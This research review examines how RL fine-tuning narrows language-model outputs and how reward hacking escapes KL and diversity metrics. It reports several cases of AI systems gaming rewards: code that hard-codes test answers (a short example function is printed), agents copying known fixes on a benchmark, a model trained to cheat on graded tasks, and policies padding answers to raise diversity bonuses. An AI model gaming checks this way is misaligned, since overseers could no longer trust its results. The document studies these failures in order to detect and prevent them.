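*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* places the cause in the updates themselves. Training reinforces an answer only when the policy samples it, so a common correct answer gets more reinforcement than a rare one. For a policy with one adjustable score per answer and perfectly smooth updates, the paper proves that the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two answers change as follows:

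$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average reward. In the example with A and B, the average reward starts at 0.32, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.68. The right-hand side is 0.30 × 0.68 − 0.02 × 0.68, or about 0.19. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, even though both earn the same reward.

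If we follow the equation until the policy is right 99% of the time, treating all wrong answers as one outcome, A has a probability of 98.5% and B has a probability of 0.5%. A is now about 200 times as likely as B, up from 15 times, and B is rarer than before training even though it is correct. The policy's KL from the base model is 1.12 nats. An equally accurate policy that kept the 15-to-1 ratio would have a KL of 1.08 nats, so a developer watching the KL would almost certainly not notice the difference.

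This calculation has no KL penalty. For this simple kind of policy, if a penalty is added with any $\beta$ above zero, the only point where the updates stop while every answer still has some probability is the penalised optimum, where A is again 15 times as likely as B. The paper's claim that a penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning therefore understates the penalty's long-run effect here. But the pull towards the optimum can be very weak. In the 99% state above, the reward pushes A and B apart about twelve times as hard as a penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ pulls them together, so a run of ordinary length could easily end far from the optimum.

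The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's share of the sampled group. If answer A makes up 12 of 16 outputs and answer B makes up 2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for A and 8 for B. In the idealised model, each answer's probability settles in proportion to its reward, so equally rewarded answers become equally likely. An answer with half the reward of another ends up half as likely, which may be more than a developer wants.

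In tests on three kinds of puzzle with several valid answers, Gemma-3 4B models tuned with ordinary GRPO and a KL penalty found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. With inverse scaling they found 44%, 90% and 61%. The comparison omits the untuned model, so we can't tell how much variety GRPO removed. Inverse scaling is also sensitive to its settings. On the first puzzle, with a minimum estimated frequency of 0.2, the model found 44% of the valid answers with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

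### Where the explanations conflict

Two other papers attribute the collapse to reverse KL itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that reverse KL speeds up the loss of variety by narrowing the policy, and that without a KL term, nothing prevents drift. They instead use forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, and compute it on samples from the initial policy. On mathematics and database queries, they report higher accuracy both on a single attempt and over several, with less forgetting of other skills. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, think that reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward answer the policy finds.

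*The Choice of Divergence* treats the reverse KL penalty as a cause of narrowing, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* treats it as a weak safeguard against narrowing. The formula for the optimal policy supports the second view, because a larger $\beta$ always moves that policy closer to the base model. If correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratios between their probabilities at any penalty strength, so any narrowing among them has another cause. With unequal rewards, a larger penalty can narrow the optimal policy by restoring the base model's preference for one answer, as happens above $\beta = 0.132$ in the simulation described earlier.

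The reported benefits of forward KL may still be real. Reverse KL gives no weight to an answer that the policy has stopped giving, but samples from the initial policy still include it. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe their method as a "rehearsal mechanism", and the gain may come mostly from training on those samples rather than from the shape of the optimal distribution. If so, their results are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' mathematics.

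GX-Chen and colleagues also differ from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* on what happens when rewards are equal. Correct answers keep the base model's variety at the penalised optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse, but lose it under the other paper's update equation. GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment, in which the numbers 1 and 2 earned the same reward, fits the update equation better. A run that reached its optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so the runs that collapsed onto one number ended far from the optimum, unless the base model already gave that number almost every time.

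### Counting correct solutions with a verifier

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, provide a more direct test. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several correct solutions, and its verifier reports which solution the model gave as well as whether it was correct. One task is to make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. The verifier counts 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 + 3 as the same solution and 9 × 6 / 3 as a different one. The other tasks are colouring graphs, writing short Python functions, choosing algebra steps and planning snacks within nutritional limits.

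Their diversity score, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), is the probability that two randomly drawn correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that give solution $c$:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_{c} q_c^2$$

The score is 0 if every correct answer gives the same solution, and 0.8 if correct answers are spread evenly over five solutions. In the example with A and B, it is 0.12 at a ratio of 15 to 1 and 0.01 at 200 to 1. Wrong answers don't affect it, whereas a plain count of different correct solutions can go up just because the model is right more often. The score is undefined for a problem with fewer than two correct answers.

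The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the five tasks with three reinforcement learning methods and measured PCMD before and after on 128 held-out problems per task. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

Some of these changes could come from differences in which problems had enough correct answers to be scored before and after training. A second check on two of the tasks largely rules this out. The researchers drew 64 new answers per problem and used only problems that could be scored both times. PCMD fell for all three models they tested, in all 30 comparisons of individual training runs. All correct answers had earned the same reward, so the rewards did not favor any one correct solution, which supports the explanation based on updates.

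Large commercial models also concentrate on few solutions. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 99% of the problems on the first three difficulty levels correctly but had an average PCMD of only 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57, though it answered only 27% correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On some tasks, even 512 attempts per problem missed most known solutions. Without checkpoints from before reward tuning, we can't tell from these figures which stage of training caused the concentration.

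### What a KL anchor changed

d'Aliberti and colleagues also added a KL penalty towards the initial policy, with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.3, while tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B. A larger $\beta$ preserved more variety but lowered the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts. The penalised optimum predicts the second effect but not the first. With equal rewards, it keeps the initial variety among correct answers at every $\beta$ above zero. The runs with small coefficients had probably not reached their optimum.

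The trade-off differed greatly between tasks. The anchor worked well on snack planning, where the initial policy already had a PCMD of 0.91. Tuning with $\beta = 0.3$ raised it to 0.93, and the tuned policy solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On the algebra task, the same coefficient gave a PCMD of only 0.10 and a success rate of 21%, compared with 82% for the researchers' own method. At $\beta = 0.3$, the best policy can multiply the base model's odds of a correct answer by at most $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. That is plenty for a task the model can already do, but it raises a 1% success rate per attempt to only 22%.

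### Replaying each solution equally often

To counter this, the researchers store one example of each correct solution the policy finds, up to 16 per problem. At each update, the program picks one problem and makes all its stored solutions slightly more likely, weighting them equally. This reinforces a solution the policy has found once as much as one it has found a thousand times, even if the rare solution no longer appears in new samples.

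Adding replay to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, raised both measures for all three model sizes. For Qwen2.5-3B, it raised average PCMD by 0.13 and success within eight attempts by 28 percentage points. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the policy found them preserved less variety, with no detectable gain in accuracy, so the equal weighting seems to matter. Replay uses extra computation because the program also has to process the stored solutions.

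Replay can preserve only solutions the policy has already found, and it needs a program that can tell them apart. On ordinary mathematics problems, where the verifier checks only the final number, every correct derivation counts as the same solution. Replay still helped Dr. GRPO on these problems, but it added little to MaxRL, which already gives more weight to rare successes. If the verifier wrongly accepts an exploit as a new solution, replay will store it and train the policy on it as often as on the genuine ones.

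## Which kinds of reward hacking leave all three metrics almost unmoved?

Distinct-n, self-BLEU and KL divergence can all stay almost flat when the reward favours a behaviour that appears in very few outputs. They can also look normal when a policy exploits the reward with fluent, varied text, although KL then rises about as much as it would if the policy were learning the intended task.

### ChatGPT's goblins

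From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit did not show up as a failing evaluation or a spike in a training metric. OpenAI checked the model's language after users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the words to be included.

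The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that it was concentrated in a personality setting called "Nerdy", whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response there as elsewhere.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. A result of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and if each were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favor those words only about 1.3% of the time, so a real preference is likely. The habit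 raised a reward meant for playful style without improving the answers, which fits the broad definition of reward hacking, though OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet during training creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, and thinks the habit can get worse when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later supervised tuning, because the next model learns it from them. OpenAI found many examples that mention the creatures in GPT-5.5's tuning data. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. KL would miss a habit that the base model had already learned this way.

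### How little the goblins add to the KL

OpenAI published no KL or diversity readings, and it didn't publish how often "goblin" appeared before the rise. Assume that it appeared in 1 in 10,000 messages. A 175% increase brings that to 2.75 in 10,000, and by the least-KL formula the change costs at least:

$$0.000275 \ln 2.75 + 0.999725 \ln \frac{0.999725}{0.9999} \approx 0.0001 \text{ nats}$$

At rates this low, the result is almost proportional to the assumed rate, so a starting rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 0.001 nats. The calculation treats the earlier ChatGPT as the base model and counts only the goblins. The total KL of a real run would be far larger, which would make the goblins' contribution even harder to detect. If estimates from single outputs have a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats, as they probably did in Amini and colleagues' experiment, detecting a change of 0.0001 nats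 at three standard errors would take more than 10 billion outputs.

Measuring the Nerdy prompts separately would help, but not much. Suppose the base model mentions goblins in 1 in 10,000 replies under every personality, and the policy mentions them 78 times as often under Nerdy. The KL divergence on Nerdy prompts is then at least 0.026 nats. If nothing changes on other prompts, the minimum averaged over all prompts is 0.0007 nats.

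A KL penalty wouldn't have prevented the rise either. Under the best policy for $\beta = 0.01$, a reward advantage of about 0.01 multiplies the odds of a goblin by 2.75. A slight preference is therefore enough to produce this habit, without the few enormous rewards that the heavy-tailed construction described earlier requires. The average reward would rise by only about 0.000002, which would be too small to notice on the reward curve.

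The diversity metrics barely change because the habit is so rare. Goblins appear in 2.75 of every 10,000 replies, so 99.6% of groups of sixteen replies contain none. Only about 1 group in 110,000 has two replies that mention them, and self-BLEU would then register one shared word among hundreds. Per-output Distinct-n might even rise slightly, since "goblin" is usually a new word in the reply where it appears. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's overused words, and a habit spread over several creatures adds to the number of different words.

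### Code that passes the tests without solving the task

In RLVR, a program that checks code usually records only whether the tests pass. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes agents that hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests try the lists [3, 8, 5] and [2, 1]. An honest solution might be:

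```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best: best = x
    return best
```

This version passes the same tests but fails on almost any other list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    if xs == [3, 8, 5]: return 8
    if xs == [2, 1]: return 2
    return 0
```

If we count only names, keywords and numbers, distinct-1 is 10/17 (0.59) for the function that solves the task and 11/18 (0.61) for the hard-coded one. Hard-coding doesn't require repetition, so it needn't lower Distinct-n.

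Self-BLEU across tasks needn't rise either, because each task has its own tests and so its own hard-coded answers. Sixteen cheats for the same task would share the test values, but sixteen honest solutions to a short task also share much of their wording. Self-BLEU would be more useful if the policy used the same trick on every task, such as a line that ends the program before the tests run.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the checker, which gives honest and faked work the same score if both produce the right result. They add that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like a total collapse in task performance.

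The KL rises if the policy learns to cheat often, but it can't be used to tell what the policy has learned. Suppose that on a set of hard tasks the base model passes by cheating 1% of the time and by solving the task 0.1% of the time. Cheating and solving both earn a reward of 1, so the best policy under a KL penalty still cheats ten times as often as it solves the task. At $\beta = 0.1$, it cheats 90.5% of the time and solves the task 9% of the time, with a KL of about 4.5 nats. If the two starting rates are swapped, the best policy solves the task 90.5% of the time and has the same KL.

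A model can cheat even with correct code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited attempts at the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successful solutions, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. A copied fix is ordinary working code, so its text doesn't show where it came from. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus could therefore probably have solved many of the tasks without copying. These were evaluation runs, but a training reward based on the same tests would reinforce copying as much as solving.

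### A model trained to cheat on graded tasks

Anthropic studied cheating on a larger scale in August 2026. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, to see how malformed tasks affect a model. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks. It also resorted to hacking in a replica of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

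On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the regular model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt included a clearly visible grader and a statement that its answer would be graded. The blog's account includes no KL or diversity measurements, so we don't know whether any of the three metrics moved. The results would depend heavily on the choice of prompts, because a developer who computed the metrics only on ordinary conversations would be sampling the situations in which the model behaved normally.

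Astral Codex Ten also discusses a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who separates "reflexes" from goal-seeking behaviour. Reflexes are habits that need no reasoning, such as a clickbait writing style. He thinks they spread from training to ordinary use, while multi-step cheating stays confined to graded tasks. The goblins and Hacker Opus both fit this division, but his evidence is mainly his everyday experience with two models. If he is right, developers should look for verbal habits on every kind of prompt and for cheating on prompts with a visible grader.

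### Measuring how common a trait is

OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing outputs with and without one suspected trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a similar idea to follow a trait through training. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the policy's outputs, and let $w(y)$ be the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. The change in the trait's rate is then the covariance of the two:

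$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(w, s)$$

This is the main term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. A trait becomes more common if the outputs that have it gain more probability than the rest, even if the reward never refers to it. In the goblin example, $w$ is 2.75 for outputs with the word, so the covariance is 0.0001 × 2.75 − 0.0001 = 0.000175, which is the whole increase.

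Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with a method like GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then paired each of 512 test questions with two different wrong suggestions and measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it.

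Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so copying probably brought a model this small high reward. The sum of the covariances over training closely matched the measured change. Each answer was a single letter between two tags, so Distinct-n and self-BLEU couldn't have distinguished a copied answer from a calculated one.

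Estimating the covariance requires each output's probability under two successive checkpoints, which takes an extra pass through the model. Counting the trait is simpler and, for a rare word, much less noisy than measuring the KL. About 110,000 outputs per checkpoint would be enough to detect a rise from 1 to 2.75 goblins per 10,000 outputs at three standard errors. Large tuning runs produce that many outputs anyway, and searching them for a word takes almost no compute.

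*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help developers address the cause of a bad trait. The team reports having verified the framework across reinforcement learning setups and models.

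Some traits take an experiment to measure. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research tested how far a model's behaviour shifts towards what it has learned its grader prefers. The average shift was 33% for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86% for a version trained to hack rewards. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the work on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after ordinary training with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but the effect didn't appear.

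Developers can also measure hacking directly by giving a model tasks with loopholes, as the safety company Gray Swan does in a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports hacking rates across 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The main limitation of all these methods is that someone has to suspect a trait before counting it. The goblin check began after a researcher noticed the word. Counts can also mislead if nobody reads some of the text being counted. For instance, OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

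### Separating hacking from falling quality

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require a named trait. It compares answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints, using the training reward and a score from an outside judge. If the reward rises and the judge's score falls, the change counts as reward hacking. If both fall, it is labeled "optimization collapse", which refers to worse answers, not mode collapse.

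Abahana applied the test to stored outputs from models about the size of GPT-2, on 64 prompts. The main judge was a Claude model that rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. These are the results for two of the PPO settings:

| Reward | Judge's score | Label | No KL penalty | $\beta = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 | 4 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 | 12 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 | 10 |
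| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 | 9 |
| One or both unchanged | | Stagnation or mixed | 136 | 93 |
| | | Total comparisons | 256 | 128 |

Without a penalty, 14.5% of the comparisons counted as hacking. The rate was 0.8% at $\beta = 0.005$ and $0.01$ but 9.4% at the stronger setting of $0.03$, so the results don't show that a stronger penalty means less hacking. The DPO and supervised tuning checkpoints had no cases of hacking.

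Reward hacking can leave the wording varied. In one case, an earlier checkpoint answered a question about tax software by recommending two real products, H&R Block and TurboTax. A later checkpoint recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed hacking between checkpoints, but the average scores never did. At $\beta = 0.03$, for example, no change in the averages counted as hacking, even though the table lists 12 cases.

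Some of the hacking cases may be noise. In the run without a penalty, both scores changed in 120 comparisons, which split 26, 37, 27 and 30 across the four combinations of rise and fall. If the two scores had moved at random and independently, each combination would have had about 30. Each comparison uses a single answer per checkpoint and a single rating per judge, so a fall in the score may be due to chance. Sampling several answers per prompt at each checkpoint would make the result much more reliable.

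Abahana also tried to predict hacking from measurements taken before each change. The predictor ranked a hacking case above a non-hacking case in 82% of random pairs. It caught 79% of the hacking cases in the test data, but only one alarm in six was correct. Its inputs included distinct-1, distinct-2 and KL. Contrary to the usual reading of these metrics, a higher distinct-1 and a lower KL both raised the predicted risk. A higher distinct-2 lowered it. Because the inputs are correlated, their weights aren't evidence of causes.

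The predictor gave the most weight to the judge's previous score, and a low previous reward also raised the predicted risk. Noise alone could produce this pattern, since unusually high scores tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise. The training and test data also shared prompts and runs, so the predictor might do worse on a new run. Abahana recommends using the predictor only to choose which outputs people or further judges should check.

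### Detectors inside the training loop

A program can also check each training output for cheating by searching for keywords or asking another language model to judge it. The tuned model's written reasoning often helps. MIRI cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in that reasoning.

Developers can lower the reward whenever such a detector flags an output. But Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can reinforce cheats that the detector doesn't recognise, so a detector that worked early in training may miss most of the cheating later. They instead direct the weight changes from flagged outputs into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even hacks that the detectors missed, while the model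 still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple detectors.

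## What happens when a diversity score is added to the reward?

Adding a diversity score to the reward often makes outputs more varied, but the score becomes part of the proxy reward, so a policy can learn to raise it without offering users anything new. MARA and replay, described earlier, avoid this problem because they help rare answers without rewarding a diversity score.

Suppose a policy answers "What should I cook?" four times with "Boil spaghetti and add tomato sauce". Its self-BLEU is 1 and its pooled distinct-1 is 0.25. After tuning with a diversity bonus, it writes:

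- Boil spaghetti and add tomato sauce
- Cook pasta, then stir in marinara
- Tonight, serve linguine with crushed tomatoes
- Make yourself some penne al pomodoro

No word occurs twice, so self-BLEU without smoothing falls to 0 and pooled distinct-1 rises to 1.0. Both diversity scores are perfect, although every answer still refers to pasta with tomato sauce.

Per-output Distinct-n is even easier to raise. "The soup is good and the bread is good" has six different words out of nine, for a distinct-1 of 0.67. Appending the rare words "zephyr quixotic obelisk" raises this to nine out of twelve, or 0.75. A weak KL penalty wouldn't prevent this. If the base model gives the three words a combined log-probability of −36, they add at most 0.036 to the penalty at $\beta = 0.001$, less than the 0.083 they add to distinct-1.

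### Penalising similarity to earlier outputs

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, put self-BLEU into the reward. Like Perez and colleagues, they trained a policy to write prompts that provoke toxic replies from another model. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, their objective is the average of:

$$R(y) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) - \lambda_E \ln \pi(x) + \lambda_B B_{\text{self-BLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{cos}}(x)$$

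Here $R$ is the estimated probability that the reply is toxic. $B_{\text{self-BLEU}}$ is minus the prompt's self-BLEU, and $B_{\text{cos}}$ is minus its cosine similarity to other prompts. Both compare the prompt with everything the policy has generated since training began, so a prompt's reward falls each time the policy repeats it. The $\lambda_E$ term is an entropy bonus, which rewards outputs that are unlikely under the policy. The two similarity terms had a weight of 1, the entropy bonus 0.01 and the KL penalty 0.001. When the prompts had to read like user instructions, the team also penalized text that a detector classed as gibberish.

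One baseline used only the toxicity reward and the KL penalty, and another rewarded variety in the target model's replies. The team measured diversity as one minus self-BLEU and one minus cosine similarity, using random subsets of 100 successful prompts to keep the batch size constant. The full method generally produced more varied prompts than either baseline, with a similar or higher success rate. Raising the KL coefficient also increased variety but reduced the success rate. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped much less than the bonuses.

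Self-BLEU and cosine similarity were in the reward, so improvements in them mainly show that the optimisation worked. A run with only the self-BLEU bonus is more informative, because its embedding diversity also rose even though nothing in its reward measured embeddings. The printed examples suggest a real but limited gain. Of nine prompts selected from the run without bonuses, seven were the same question. With the bonuses, all nine were different, but five were about sex.

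The entropy bonus alone slightly raised embedding diversity and left self-BLEU unchanged. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, point out that entropy ignores what outputs contain. They add a second term to it, which penalises a policy for spreading its probability over similar outputs:

$$\alpha H(\pi) - \gamma \sum_{y,\, y'} k(y, y')\, \pi(y)\, \pi(y')$$

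$H$ is the entropy and $k$ is the similarity of two outputs. Suppose two of three answers are paraphrases, with a similarity of 1, and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. Giving each answer a third of the probability maximises entropy, at 1.10 nats, but the paraphrased idea then gets two-thirds of the total. Giving each paraphrase a quarter and the third answer half splits the probability evenly between the two ideas. This lowers the entropy to 1.04 nats and the similarity sum from 0.56 to 0.50. An entropy bonus alone therefore favours the policy that gives more probability to the idea with more wordings.

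### Why multiplying differs from adding

Hong and colleagues add their bonuses to the reward, so an output can earn a bonus even if it fails at the task. Multiplying the quality score by the diversity score has a different effect. Consider a good answer that the policy gives often and a string of random words:

| Output | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, common answer | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
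| Random words | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Training on the sum favours the random words, while training on the product favours the good answer. If diversity has weight $w$ in the sum, the random words score higher whenever $w$ is above 0.83. The right weight depends on the scales of both scores, and Hong and colleagues list having to tune it as a limitation of their method. A product needs no such weight, because multiplying every diversity score by the same constant doesn't change which output scores highest.

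However, the product depends on where zero falls on the quality scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score would not affect ordinary tuning. Here it would change the products to 0.18 and 1.05, and the random words would score higher. Negative scores also teach the policy to make its bad outputs alike, because an output with a quality of −1 and a diversity of 1 gets −1, while a near-copy of another bad output gets close to 0.

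### Rewarding different words or different meanings

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a product in their method, DARLING:

$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(x, y_i) \times \text{Div}(y_i)$$

$\text{Div}(y_i)$ is the share of the other outputs for the same prompt that differ from $y_i$ in meaning, according to a trained classifier. If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug", each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1.

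To test whether a measure that needs less compute would work, the team replaced the classifier with a 4-gram bonus, the share of an output's four-token sequences that occur in no other output for the prompt. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, and a reward model supplied the quality score. The win rate in the table is corrected for length and comes from a judge that compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The number of distinct answers is the average per prompt on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that call for varied responses.

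| Training reward | Win rate | Distinct answers | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality only | 52.6% | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × 4-gram bonus | 53.8% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × meaning bonus (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

When quality was the only reward, the number of distinct answers fell by more than half, while Distinct-4 rose slightly. The 4-gram bonus raised Distinct-4 almost as much as DARLING did, but it reversed only 44% of the drop in distinct answers.

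All three tuned models in the table were trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO, which keeps the division, had a win rate of 48.7% and 2.08 distinct answers. Li and colleagues use standard GRPO as their main baseline, so more than half of DARLING's headline gain in win rate comes from removing the division, a change unrelated to diversity.

Adding the meaning bonus gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers, nearly as good as multiplying by it. The team had first put both scores on the same scale, which avoids much of the weighting problem. In this experiment, measuring meaning instead of wording mattered far more than how the scores were combined.

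NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers is only a partly independent check on DARLING. NoveltyBench uses its own classifier, but Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on the same human judgments. Each classifier agrees with people on just under 80% of pairs, and the two may well make some of the same mistakes.

Some of the printed answers suggest what a policy could exploit. When asked to pick a number, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 53 four times before DARLING training. Afterwards, it gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the answers included the claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator. The model was only generating text, so the claim was almost certainly false. Li and colleagues consider varied explanations a strength even when the answer repeats. But these explanations are padding for someone who wanted a number, and they may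 lead a classifier to count two answers of 53 as different.

### How a policy gamed the 4-gram bonus

The clearest case of gaming comes from competition mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, multiplied by either bonus. For this task, they trained a new classifier to recognise whether two solutions use different strategies. These are the averages over four competitions:

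| Training reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × 4-gram bonus | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × strategy bonus (DARLING) | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The policy trained with the 4-gram bonus often switched to another language or wrote about how difficult the problem was. In one example, it gave its final answer, then added sections on what it had learned, similar problems and how hard it would rate the question.

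Multiplying correctness by the diversity score didn't prevent this padding because the padded answers could still be correct. Suppose a correct solution has 200 four-token sequences, 80 of which occur in no other solution, so its reward is 80/200, or 0.4. If the policy adds a reflection with another 200 sequences, all of them unique, the reward rises to 280/400, or 0.7. Multiplication withholds the bonus from wrong answers, but it doesn't distinguish a new method from irrelevant text added to an old one.

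### A quality threshold for the diversity bonus

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026), pays the diversity bonus only to answers that reach a minimum quality. For each prompt, the policy writes six answers, each under a different instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The reward for answer $i$ is:

$$r_i = r_{\text{qual}}(y_i) + 100\, g(y_i)\, d(y_i) + \text{penalties}, \qquad d(y_i) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

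The gate $g$ is 1 if the answer's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold somewhat above the lowest score among five answers from the untuned model to the same prompt. The distance $d$ is measured between the answer's embedding $e_i$ and its nearest neighbour. If five answers are identical and one is unusual, the identical ones get no bonus, whereas an average distance would give them some. The penalties apply to long answers, changes of language and mentions of the role.

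In the two-output example, with a threshold of 0.5, the random words would get no bonus, however large its weight. Once an answer passes the gate, higher quality doesn't increase its bonus, as it would with the product. With a weight of 100, diversity probably matters more than quality among answers that pass.

The researchers tested what happens without the gate by training Qwen3-8B on a plain weighted sum. The table shows accuracy on seven general tests, with and without the role instructions, and two diversity measures on open-ended prompts. The discriminator is a separate network trained to tell whether two answers differ in content.

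| Training reward | Accuracy, no roles | Accuracy, with roles | Embedding distance | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 | 0.401 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 | 0.656 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 | 0.422 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 | 0.632 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 | 0.621 |
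| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 | 0.444 |

Adding the diversity score to the reward modestly increased variety at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it made the answers nearly all wrong and almost as different from one another as unrelated texts. A developer who tested the model only without roles would have missed this failure, because accuracy there was 64.5%, slightly above the untuned model's 62.9%.

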